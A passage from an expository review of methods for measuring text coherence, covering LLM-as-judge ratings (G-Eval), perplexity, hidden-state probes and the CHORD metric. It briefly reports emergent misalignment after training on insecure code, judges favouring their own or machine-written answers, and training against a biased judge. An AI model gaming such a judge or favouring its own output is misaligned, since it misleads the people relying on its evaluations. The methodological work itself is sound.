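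The results for repetition conflict in a similar way. Fabbri and colleagues found a system-level tau of -0.38 between coherence and the share of repeated words in a summary. That would be consistent with a negative correlation for the entity graph, which gives higher scores to texts that repeat nouns. But RC, which also measures repetition, had a tau of 0.45 in the DiscoScore comparison. RC counts only content words, so it isn't identical to the measure Fabbri and colleagues used.

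At the system level, neither study shows that the graph is better or worse than chance. Random scores had a 95% interval from -0.41 to 0.53, which includes both of the graph's results, 0.42 and -0.25. For summaries of the same article, Steen and Markert's version had a tau of -0.11, with an interval from -0.19 to -0.02, so it probably ranks the less coherent summary higher slightly more often than not.

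### Later checks on metrics

Researchers have since found the same problems in other areas, mostly translation and factual accuracy. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, tested whether a metric's score indicates the same quality for every system. They used XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human ratings in a 2023 translation competition. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of -5.2 for the best system and -10.2 for the worst, on a scale where 0 means no errors.

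The SysDep measure first estimates the human rating that each XCOMET score corresponds to across all systems. It uses these estimates to predict each system's average human rating, then subtracts the actual average. SysDep is the gap between the highest and lowest results. For Chinese to English, these were 2.00 for the most overrated system and -0.82 for the most underrated, so SysDep was 2.82. The actual averages of all 15 systems spanned only 4.47 points. Unlike a bias matrix, SysDep gives the size of the bias on the human rating scale.

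Organisers of translation competitions have also adopted deliberately useless metrics like the capitals rule. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes these "sentinel" metrics, one of which scores a translation using only the source text. A sound method of comparing metrics with human judgments should rank it low. It came 25th under three methods and 13th under a fourth, so the fourth evidently rewards something other than the ability to judge translations.

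*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) trained a small classifier to predict human judgements from surface features such as word overlap, then used the classifier's confidence to sort summaries into easy, medium and hard. Every metric did best on the easy summaries, and even the strongest did poorly on the hard ones. Coherence researchers could run the same test using length, capitals and repetition, and report each metric's results on the summaries where those features don't help predict human judgements.

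Language-model judges can prefer their own answers, much as BARTScore prefers BART. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average they placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first, and the size of the effect didn't follow the quality of the judge's answers. Such a preference isn't always bias, since a model's answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses how simple comparisons confuse bias with better quality, a problem that inverted pairs address in a bias matrix.

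Recent work also suggests a limit to Steen and Markert's approach. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) tested metrics of writing style in several languages and found that the metrics' performance depended on how unevenly the human ratings were distributed and how well the raters agreed. The same should apply within a single system. If nearly all of a system's summaries have the top rating for coherence, even a good metric will have a low intra-system correlation, because the ratings barely differ.

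## How well do language models judge coherence when asked for a rating?

A researcher can describe coherence to a general-purpose language model and ask it for a rating, rather than train a metric. The model needs no reference text or damaged examples, and it can rate any quality that someone can define in words. However, its coherence rating may also reflect other qualities.

### The G-Eval procedure

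Much of the usual procedure comes from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*. It has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a prompt that states the task and the criterion. For SummEval, the coherence criterion repeats the definition that the human raters used.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes its own list of evaluation steps.
3. The model reads the prompt, the steps, the news article and the summary, and gives a rating from 1 to 5.
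4. A program averages the five possible ratings, weighted by how probable the model finds each one.

The final score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

where *s*ᵢ is a possible rating and *p*(*s*ᵢ) is its probability. Here are two summaries with invented probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 3.31 |
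| Summary B | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 2.92 |

The most probable rating for both summaries is 3, so whole-number ratings would tie. The weighted score puts A ahead because most of the remaining probability is on 4 for A and on 2 for B. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers asked it to rate each summary 20 times and estimated the probability of each rating from how often it appeared.

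G-Eval with GPT-4 had a text-level Spearman correlation of 0.582 with SummEval's coherence ratings, slightly higher than UniEval's and slightly lower than that of CoUDA, a later classifier. Its lead over UniEval was much larger for relevance (0.547 against 0.426).

The procedure's two refinements, the evaluation steps and the weighting, each made little difference to GPT-4's coherence ratings. The correlation was 0.564 without the steps and 0.560 without the weighting. The weighting mattered more for GPT-3.5, whose correlation fell from 0.440 to 0.359 without it.

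The generated steps can also change the criterion. In one step for coherence, the judge must check whether the summary covers the article's main topic and key points, which falls under relevance in SummEval. In one printed version, another step uses a scale of 1 to 10 but has 5 as the highest score. Because of errors like these, it helps to read generated steps before using them.

Liu and colleagues also found that G-Eval may favour machine-written text. On average, GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above summaries by freelance writers, even when people preferred the writers' summaries. Those preferences are a weak standard because the raters barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). But developers who trained a model to earn high scores from such a judge could reinforce any such bias instead of improving the text.

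### Reasoning before the rating

Many evaluators now ask the judge to analyse the text before rating it. In the study by Hu and colleagues, this raised the Pearson correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and SummEval's coherence ratings from 0.44 to 0.58. Showing GPT-3.5 one rated example as well lowered the correlation to 0.42.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the weighted average is harder to estimate when a judge writes an analysis before rating, because the probabilities of its ratings then depend on that analysis. Suppose a judge reads the scrambled bridge text many times. In half of its analyses it notices that "They" refers to nobody the text has introduced, and gives a 2 with near certainty. In the other half it misses the problem and gives a 4, again with near certainty. The weighted average from any one run would be close to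 2 or 4, although the average across runs is 3. The solution is to sample many complete analyses and average their ratings. Maia Polo and colleagues used 50 per text, which is expensive with a large model.

### Which errors lower a coherence rating?

A judge's correlation with SummEval's coherence ratings can't show whether the judge responds to coherence, because those ratings are closely related to SummEval's ratings of other qualities. Hu and colleagues therefore damaged one quality of the text at a time and checked which of the judge's ratings fell.

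They defined 11 aspects of quality: fluency, coherence, grammaticality, simplicity, readability, faithfulness, non-contradiction, non-hallucination, informativeness, adequacy and overall quality. Some include others. Readability, for example, covers both coherence and grammaticality. They then designed 18 perturbations, each aimed at one aspect:

| Target | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Fluency | repetition, passive voice, inverted word order |
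| Coherence | wrong connectives, exchanged sentences |
| Grammaticality | wrong verb forms, exchanged words, spelling mistakes |
| Simplicity | uncommon phrases, complex sentences |
| Informativeness | shortened content, vaguer terms, deleted sentences |
| Non-hallucination | added details, added continuation |
| Non-contradiction | different entities, conflicting facts, negation |

The 1,000 original texts were news summaries, dialogue summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables. GPT-4 wrote or improved most of them, so they were good enough for damage to be noticeable, and GPT-3.5 rated them close to 5 on every aspect. Forty people checked a sample of the damaged texts. When given detailed definitions, they agreed in 94.4% of cases with the researchers' expectations about which aspects the damage should make worse.

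One original text is a three-sentence summary of a chat. Josh wants a tablet but can't decide on a brand. Brian prefers other makes to Apple and points out that a Samsung would cost less. In the last sentence, Josh plans to call Brian after work "to talk about it". The sentence exchange swaps the first and last sentences, so the text opens with a planned call about an "it" that hasn't been introduced. The connective test puts "Therefore" before Brian's opinion and "However" before the call.

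The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average ratings fell:

| Damage | Coherence | Fluency | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connectives | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Exchanged sentences | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.16 | 3.27 | 1.22 |
| Exchanged words | 1.74 | 2.97 | 1.32 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.91 | 2.80 | 3.68 |

The two kinds of damage aimed at coherence hardly affected the coherence rating, and both lowered the fluency rating slightly more. Conflicting facts lowered the coherence rating by nearly three points, about 19 times as much as exchanging sentences did. In the conflicting version of the example, Brian recommends Apple and warns against Samsung, which contradicts the source dialogue, but the summary still reads as a connected whole.

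It is partly reasonable that ratings dropped only slightly when coherence was damaged, because a reader can still work out what happened to Josh. But that doesn't explain why coherence ratings fell so much more for errors that leave the organisation intact.

GPT-4 was better at lowering the ratings that should fall, but worse at leaving the others unchanged, especially after grammatical or factual errors. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically as a judge, did worst at both.

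Results were similar on the undamaged SummEval summaries. GPT-4's scores matched human scores better overall than GPT-3.5's did, but seemed to distinguish even less well between the four qualities. Sometimes a model's scores for one quality matched the human scores for a different quality more closely than the human scores for the same quality.

Hu and colleagues tried several remedies. They told the judge to consider only the stated criterion, had it list errors before rating, had it check its own evaluation, and gave it the definitions of the other aspects. None helped much in general. More detailed definitions made the scores for different aspects somewhat less alike, but the overall pattern of ratings hardly changed. Errors of grammar and fact lowered the ratings even when the prompt gave no criterion, so the researchers suspect that the models penalize such errors by default.

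### Consistent judges that disagree with people

A judge that gives the same text the same rating every time isn't necessarily reliable, since one that rated everything 70 would also be perfectly consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured consistency separately from agreement with people. Nine people and two small judge models that run on a local computer scored, from 0 to 100, 300 answers written by a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Each judge model scored every answer three times.

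| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people's | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The more consistent of the two judges agreed less with the human raters. The judges' scores also correlated more with each other (0.53) than with the human average. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, because their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, unusually high for ratings of text.

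These scores are for overall quality. One of the rubric's five points covers coherence and clarity together, so the study doesn't show how well the judges rate coherence alone. On the writing questions, where organisation probably matters most, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.13.

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, did ask for separate coherence ratings. They studied whether quantization, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision to save memory, harms the explanations that models give for their own answers. They tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5, each in full precision and in three quantized versions, 12 versions in all. Forty-eight people and three newer model judges from 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B) rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

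The language models' coherence ratings for ordinary written explanations were largely consistent with one another. The Pearson correlation was 0.82 between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.69 between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma. None of the models' ratings correlated significantly with the human ratings. GPT-OSS-120B came closest, with *r* = 0.498 and *p* = 0.10.

That correlation is based on only 12 pairs of averages, one pair for each version of the model. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.11 to 0.83, so good agreement is still possible. But much of the correlation comes from a single quantized version of the 32-billion-parameter model, which both the people and GPT-OSS-120B rated lowest for coherence. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.17.

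DeepSeek-R1's average coherence rating was 5.00, the maximum, for seven of the 12 versions, while people's averages for the same seven ranged from 2.63 to 3.71. When a model gives nearly every text the top rating, its ratings can't reveal a small loss of quality.

The study also covered counterfactual examples, in which the model edits an input just enough to change its own answer. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B didn't even agree with each other about the coherence of these examples. Raters were told to evaluate only the edited premise, which is typically one sentence in this dataset, so they had little discourse to judge.

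Language-model judges may agree with one another because they share the same biases. Maia Polo and colleagues compared six judges, including GPT-4.1, with human ratings and preferences on two large datasets. All six gave longer answers lower scores than people did. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers, the judges also gave less credit for creative and engaging writing than people did. The researchers suggest that the judges acquired these tendencies from similar training. Agreement from a second model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from a second person.

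One partial correction is to fit a statistical model to a small set of human ratings and use it to adjust the language model's scores. With 20 to 320 human labels, the adjusted scores predicted people's judgements better than the raw scores did. These were overall judgements, and this kind of adjustment can't restore a distinction that the language model never made.

### Do newer judges still merge criteria?

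The judges that Hu and colleagues tested are several generations old. Wang and colleagues give some newer evidence, because their raters and judges scored trustworthiness as well as coherence. From the published averages for the 12 versions, one can calculate how closely the two qualities follow each other:

| Correlation between coherence and trustworthiness | Explanations | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
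| People | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 27B | -0.15 | 0.89 |

On ordinary explanations, two of the three judges separated the qualities much less than people did. Gemma separated them completely, but its averages varied so little that this result may be mostly noise. On counterfactuals, people merged the two qualities as much as any judge did. Judges from 2025 therefore still merge the qualities, but in these data they aren't consistently worse than people. Twelve averages are too few to be conclusive, and readers may trust an explanation less because it is hard to follow. Repeating the 18 perturbations with current models would be a more direct test.

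### Coherence ratings as an experimental control

Researchers also use coherence ratings in experiments that have little to do with discourse, to check whether altering a model has damaged its ability to write. Such damage may be why the model's behaviour changed.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They filtered answers by a coherence score so that garbled text wouldn't count as evidence that the models' values had changed.

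Such a filter works only if the judge doesn't confuse incoherence with harmfulness or error. Suppose an altered model gives 100 readable answers, of which 10 are harmful. If the judge wrongly rates half of the harmful answers as incoherent because it objects to their content, five harmful answers remain out of 95, and the measured rate falls from 10% to about 5%. Conflicting facts lowered coherence ratings in Hu and colleagues' tests, which shows that this kind of error is possible, but not that it happened in this experiment.

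Other experiments build the rating into the result. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, study steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes in order to strengthen or weaken a trait such as sycophancy. In one comparison of steering methods, they use the score

$$S = \frac{(b - t)\,a}{100}$$

where *b* is the strength of the trait before steering, *t* is its strength afterwards, and *a* is the coherence of the steered answers, all from 0 to 100. If steering lowers a trait from 60 to 20 and coherence is 90, *S* is 36. If coherence is only 25, *S* is 10. Discounting the effect makes sense, because a model that writes nonsense will also show less sycophancy. With one of the strongest settings in the study, the smallest model's average coherence was below 25 for all seven traits.

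The same study shows how a badly worded criterion can undermine the control. Its original prompt told the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to ignore factual correctness but also required "no hallucinations" for the highest score. Hallucination was one of the traits under study, so a change in it could alter the coherence score even if the answers were equally well organised.

For their main comparison, Razdan and Balamurugan rescored 960 saved answers with a new prompt and a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Under the new prompt, the judge assesses whether the answer is intelligible, whether its ideas connect and how well it is organised, regardless of whether it is true. Some effects changed direction. For sycophancy in the smallest model, the average difference in coherence between two versions of the steering method went from -0.6 to +1.3 points. Because both the judge and the prompt had changed,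 it is unclear which caused the reversal. Neither difference is large enough to matter much.

The new scores have a different weakness. Of the 960 answers, 872 received 100, including every answer in seven of the 12 combinations of model and trait. The control can therefore show that the steering didn't ruin the text, but not that two versions are equally coherent. The judge was also not perfectly consistent. It scored identical answers to the same question differently in two of 195 pairs, by 10 points in one pair and 20 in the other.

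### Refusals and the wording of the criterion

A refusal such as "I can't help with that request" is clear and well formed. It should score high if the criterion concerns only how ideas connect, but low if the criterion also requires a useful answer to the question.

Whether a coherence filter keeps or removes refusals can change an experiment's result. Suppose an altered model gives 10 harmful answers, 40 refusals and 50 ordinary answers. If the filter keeps the refusals, the rate of harmful answers is 10%. If it removes them, the rate is 10 out of 60, or about 17%. The average coherence score also depends on how refusals are scored. If the other 60 answers average 80, the overall average is 88 when refusals score 100 and 48 when they score 0.

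Razdan and Balamurugan include refusals in the coherence scores but leave them out of the trait scores. Only 23 of the 960 answers were refusals, so this choice had little effect. It would matter more in a study of harmful requests, where refusals are common.

Other wordings of the question also cover qualities besides coherence. Wang and colleagues asked whether an explanation is "sensible and clear, and effectively captures the rationale". An explanation can be well organised and still give the wrong reason, so this wording partly measures whether the content is right. Two studies that report "coherence" may therefore get different results because they asked different questions.

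Better wording is necessary, but the tests by Hu and colleagues suggest it isn't sufficient, since their judges behaved much the same whatever the definition. One can check a particular judge and prompt with three versions of the bridge text: the original, the scrambled version, and one in which the bridge reopens in November instead of October. If the judge has an article that gives October as the date, the November version is factually wrong but just as coherent as the original. A judge that lowers its coherence rating more for the wrong month than for the scrambled order is responding mainly to accuracy.

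## Do a model's probabilities and internal states reveal incoherence that its ratings miss?

A language model that rates a text also computes a probability for each token, based on the tokens before it, and hidden states, which are the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Incoherence could affect these probabilities or hidden states without affecting the rating.

### Predictability and repetition

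The average log probability of a text's tokens measures how predictable the text is to a model. BARTScore uses the same average, but its model is given another text first. Many studies instead report perplexity, which is *e*<sup>−ℓ</sup> if the average is ℓ, so a lower perplexity means a more predictable text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The three-token example for BARTScore, with an average of -1.07, has a perplexity of 2.9.

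Predictability can reflect repetition as well as coherence, because a sentence is easier to predict both when it follows from the ones before it and when it repeats them. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) studies the effect of repetition by giving a model 100 copies of a sentence in a row and tracking the probability of its tokens. If, for example, each token had a probability of 0.1 in the first copy and 0.9 in the later ones, one copy would have a perplexity of 10 and five copies would have a perplexity of 1.7, so the repetitive text would get the better score.

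Real output has the same problem. Liu and colleagues, who designed CHORD, had GPT-2 continue web pages by always choosing the most probable next token. These continuations had a perplexity of 2.9, compared with 27.7 for the human originals. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that text with such a low perplexity tends to get stuck in loops, and recommends aiming for the perplexity of human text instead of the lowest possible value.

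That advice rules out simple loops but not all nonsense. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, took the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages and repeated the list until it was 1,024 tokens long. The result had a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web pages. Ratings did reveal the incoherence. When four language-model judges compared samples of text, three of them ranked this list, and three other kinds of nonsense, below the output of every trained model in the study.

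An earlier mention of a word can make an incoherent sentence more predictable. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The models correctly gave the last "apple" a lower probability than in coherent versions of the story, but a higher one than in incoherent versions that had mentioned only pears. People are prone to a similar illusion and read the incoherent sentence faster if the matching word has come up before. Predictability therefore reflects both coherence and which words have already occurred.

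### When "coherence" means predictability

Some researchers use average log probability as a coherence score. Garcés Arias (2026), in *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared such a score with human ratings of 250 texts. Qwen 2.5 generated the texts by continuing 50 openings from news and encyclopedia articles, using five methods of choosing tokens, and a different model, OPT-2.7B, calculated the probabilities.

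The study recalculates each text's average log probability after every token, which gives a curve. It does this for both the machine texts and a human continuation of each opening. Dynamic time warping stretches two curves to line them up as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. A machine text scores well if its curve is close, on average, to the 50 human curves.

A second set of curves tracks repetition:

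$$d = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}$$

For example, "the bridge closed the bridge closed" has five pairs of neighbouring words, three of them distinct. It has four runs of three words, three of them distinct, and three runs of four words, all distinct. The score is 0.60 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.45. A text that never repeats a pair of words scores 1.

Two people rated the overall quality of each text. Closeness to the human predictability curves had a Spearman correlation of 0.146 with their average rating, while closeness to the human repetition curves had a correlation of 0.536. The curves may be unnecessary, because the repetition score of the finished text had a correlation of 0.511 without any comparison with human writing.

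These figures don't show that repetition is a better measure of coherence than predictability. The raters judged overall quality, and their ratings agreed only moderately (a Spearman correlation of 0.529). Repetition may have been the easiest fault to notice. The original bridge text and the scrambled one also get the same repetition score, 1, because neither repeats a pair of words. Still, when a result is reported for "coherence", it helps to check whether it means average log probability, which had little relation to people's ratings of these texts.

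### Stories with one contradiction

Probabilities are more informative when two texts differ in only one respect. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of short stories. Psychologists had designed 18 of them for research on human readers, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from the language model Claude.

The two stories in each pair share an introduction, a target sentence and an ending, and differ only in a passage before the target sentence. In one incoherent story, that passage establishes that Mary is a vegetarian, and she later orders a cheeseburger. In the coherent version, the passage is compatible with her order. In fifteen pairs, the incoherent story has this kind of conflict between a character's traits and behaviour. In the other ten, it has an event that doesn't fit the setting, as when a man puts on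 faded jeans to go to a formal restaurant.

The researchers tested six open models in three ways.

- Perplexity: they measured the perplexity of the target sentence after each version of the story.
- Probes: they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether a story is coherent, and tested it on pairs it hadn't seen. It used the hidden state either at the end of the target sentence or at the end of the story.
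- Explicit answers: they asked the model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7, and to say whether it was true that the story seemed coherent. Each question had 30 variants.

The table shows how accurately each method separated coherent from incoherent stories.

| Model | Probe, target sentence | Probe, end of story | Perplexity, target sentence | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 88.0% | 59.4% |
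| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 88.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0% | 60.0% | 84.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 84.2% | 62.5% | 77.2% | 73.7% |

On the 7-point scale, Llama 3.1 70B separated the two kinds of story best. The paper reports a gap of 1.66 points, although its averages, 6.47 and 4.61, differ by 1.86. The gap was less than one point for four of the six models. The last two models in the table reason before they answer, but this didn't reliably help. In one case, Qwen 3 treated it as odd that a character who goes for walks also does other exercise.

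The comparison favours the internal measures because they use information that a model rating a story isn't given. The probe at the target sentence and the perplexity calculation both require knowing where the contradiction is, and the probe also learns from labelled stories. The probe at the end of the story is a fairer comparison because it doesn't need the location. It beat the explicit answers for four models but did worse for Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B. With only 50 stories, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

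Perplexity is also much better for comparing two versions of a story than for judging one story alone. In the 18 original pairs, Llama 3.1 70B's average perplexity on the target sentence was 11.7 when a character acted against an established trait, but 16.0 in the coherent stories of the other type. A cut-off low enough to flag the first group would therefore flag many coherent stories too. All six models show this pattern.

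It is also unclear whether the probes detect incoherence or surprise. De Langis and colleagues point out that the hidden states may reflect how unexpected an event is, and a good story often contains unexpected events that make sense.

### How CHORD works

CHORD uses hidden states to compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human texts. It doesn't require training a probe on labelled texts or matching each generated text to a human one.

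1. A program puts each text into a prompt that starts "This paragraph:" and ends "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:".
2. A language model, by default Qwen3.5-27B, processes the prompt but doesn't write an answer.
3. The program takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token from the model's third-to-last layer. At that point the model has processed the whole text and the instruction, so this vector of 5,120 numbers can reflect both.
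4. The program measures how far apart the two collections of vectors are.

The prompt also makes the position of an error matter less. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, when the program used the last token of the bare text, an off-topic sentence at the end of a passage had 16.4 times as much effect as one at the beginning. With the coherence prompt, the ratio was 1.7.

The last step uses a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two vectors into a similarity:

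$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The scale σ is the median distance between pairs of human texts in a separate sample. For generated vectors *g* and human vectors *r*, CHORD is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{CHORD} = \frac{1}{N_G^2}\sum_{i,j} k(g_i,g_j) + \frac{1}{N_R^2}\sum_{i,j} k(r_i,r_j) - \frac{2}{N_G N_R}\sum_{i,j} k(g_i,r_j)$$

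The score is the average similarity within the generated collection, plus the average similarity within the human collection, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the collections are alike, texts are as similar across them as within them, so the score is close to 0.

Suppose each hidden state is a single number and σ is 1. Two human texts have the values 0 and 1, and two generated texts have the values 2 and 3. The average similarity is 0.80 within each collection and 0.22 between them, so the score is 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.44, or 1.16. If the generated texts also had the values 0 and 1, the score would be 0. If both generated texts had the value 0, the score would be 0.20, even though each one matches a human text exactly. CHORD therefore penalises a lack of variety as well as incoherence.

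### Damage and harmless paraphrase

Liu and colleagues tested the effects of damage and harmless paraphrase on 500 human passages. A metric's selectivity is its response to the damage minus its response to the paraphrase, and they count the damage as detected only if selectivity is reliably above 0.

Each metric's response is scaled by how much its result varies between random samples of human text, so that different metrics can be compared. A response of 84.3 means the result is 84.3 standard deviations above the average for two human samples.

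One of the metrics they compared with CHORD is MAUVE. It turns each text into a vector, usually with GPT-2, and sorts the vectors into clusters. *P* and *Q* are the shares of generated and human texts in each cluster. MAUVE mixes them as *M* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q* and measures how far each is from the mixture with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical shares. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve that these points trace as λ goes from 0 to 1:

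$$\left(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M)},\ e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M)}\right)$$

where *c* is a constant. A score near 1 means a close match. For the damage tests, the researchers used a related distance based on the same clusters, so higher numbers mean a bigger difference.

The table gives the responses to the most severe version of each edit.

| Edit | Perplexity | MAUVE (GPT-2) | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
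| Reversed causes | 0.8 | 23.1 | 25.6 |
| Contradictions | 1.1 | 27.6 | 84.3 |
| Sentences that don't follow | 0.5 | 21.0 | 331 |
| Off-topic sentences | 1.8 | 18.9 | 79.7 |
| Reordered sentences | 7.4 | 24.5 | 358 |
| Shuffled words | 46.9 | 1.1 | 740 |
| Duplicated sentences | 62.4 | 56.5 | 857 |
| Sentences from other models | 62.4 | 35.8 | 1150 |
| Sentences from other documents | 35.9 | 44.9 | 1082 |
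| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 27.3 | 6.0 |

MAUVE responds almost equally to contradictions and paraphrase, so its selectivity for contradictions is only 0.3, against 78.3 for CHORD. MAUVE also responds far more to paraphrase than to shuffled words. Perplexity does detect duplicated sentences here, because the test counts perplexity that is either higher or lower than that of human text.

Most of CHORD's advantage comes from its vectors. Combining them with MAUVE's clusters still detected all nine kinds of damage, while combining GPT-2 vectors with CHORD's distance formula detected only three. Franca and Tong reached a similar conclusion when they compared text generators. Changing the distance formula hardly altered the rankings, but changing the model that supplied the vectors moved one generator from second place to ninth.

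CHORD was less reliable when the damage was milder. Across all severities, it detected 10 of 12 conditions involving contradictions, reversed causes, bad transitions and off-topic sentences. It missed passages with a single reversed cause. Some of these edits may not fit their labels. The paper's example of a reversed cause changes "opt out" to "opt in", which reverses the meaning of the sentence but not a cause.

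A Qwen model had made the edits, so CHORD might have been detecting the style of its own model family. The researchers repeated the test with edits by a Mistral model, and CHORD detected 11 of the 12 conditions. A harder problem is that a contradiction, unlike a paraphrase, changes a passage's meaning, so CHORD could be responding partly to the new claim. One could test this by changing a detail that nothing else in the passage depends on.

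### Rankings of real systems

Liu and colleagues compared CHORD with human judgement using an earlier study in which people chose which of two continuations made more sense. CHORD had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the resulting ranking. The ranking contains only eight versions of GPT-2, which combine four model sizes with two methods of choosing tokens. CHORD put 27 of the 28 pairs in the same order as people did.

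Fréchet-BERT Distance, which compares the average and spread of BERT vectors in two collections, reached 0.93 and ranked 26 pairs correctly, but it failed to detect contradictions or reordered sentences in the damage tests. A metric can evidently rank these eight versions well without being sensitive to such errors, so the 0.98 is weak evidence that CHORD measures coherence. Smaller versions of GPT-2 may write worse in many ways at once, so other differences in quality probably confound the ranking.

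In another experiment, CHORD placed text by two GPT-2 models closer to human text than the output of four experimental models that refine a whole passage in several steps. Two people who compared 60 pairs of texts broadly agreed with this ordering, preferring the human text in 48% of judgements against GPT-2 and in 89% against the experimental models.

However, the human collection in that experiment is an imperfect standard of coherence. To get passages of equal length, the researchers joined documents and cut them into pieces of 512 tokens. A language-model judge gave these pieces an average of only 3.96 out of 10, probably in part because some jump from one document to another. As with DiscoScore, a good score means only that the texts are close to the reference, which may itself be incoherent.

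### When do hidden states add anything?

Liu and colleagues had the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, rate the damaged passages from 0 to 10, and also used an adapted version of G-Eval. Both judges detected all nine kinds of damage at full severity, so the ratings didn't miss these errors, at least when averaged over hundreds of passages. GPT-3.5's coherence ratings had barely fallen when Hu and colleagues exchanged sentences. This suggests that newer judges are better at detecting incoherence, although the two studies used different texts and measures.

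| Method, all with Qwen3.5-27B | Contradictions | Reversed causes | Harmless paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 16.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| G-Eval | 9.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| CHORD | 84.3 | 25.6 | 6.0 |

CHORD responds more strongly than the judges to the damage, but the judges hardly respond to paraphrase. CHORD's response to contradictions is 14 times its response to paraphrase, while the ratio for the direct rating is 54. The second ratio is very imprecise because the direct rating's response to paraphrase, 0.3, is well within the random variation between human samples. CHORD's larger numbers don't by themselves make it the better detector. They might allow it to find milder damage or work with fewer texts, but the study reports the judges' results only for the most severe damage. Unlike CHORD, the judges can also score individual passages. However, the direct prompt asked for overall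 quality along with consistency and flow, so its ratings don't measure coherence alone.

For single texts, the best evidence that hidden states contain information a model's ratings miss comes from probes trained on human ratings. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate the SummEval summaries. They trained probes to predict experts' ratings from the models' hidden states, using 1,280 summaries for training and the other 320 for testing. The table shows agreement with the experts on coherence, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

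| Judge | Its own ratings | Probe on its hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Part of this gain comes from training on the experts' ratings, which the judges didn't have. To check this, Haldar and colleagues also trained a probe on the judges' output. It agreed with the experts more than the judges did, but less than the probe trained on hidden states. The same articles and summarisation systems appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe could also improve its agreement by recognising which system wrote a summary. Differences between systems account for at most 31% of the variation in the experts' ratings, which limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. Testing the probes on systems left out of training would show whether they rely on it.

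Probes may be most useful when a judge gives nearly every text the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that probes detect differences in answer quality that the judge's output probabilities don't show.

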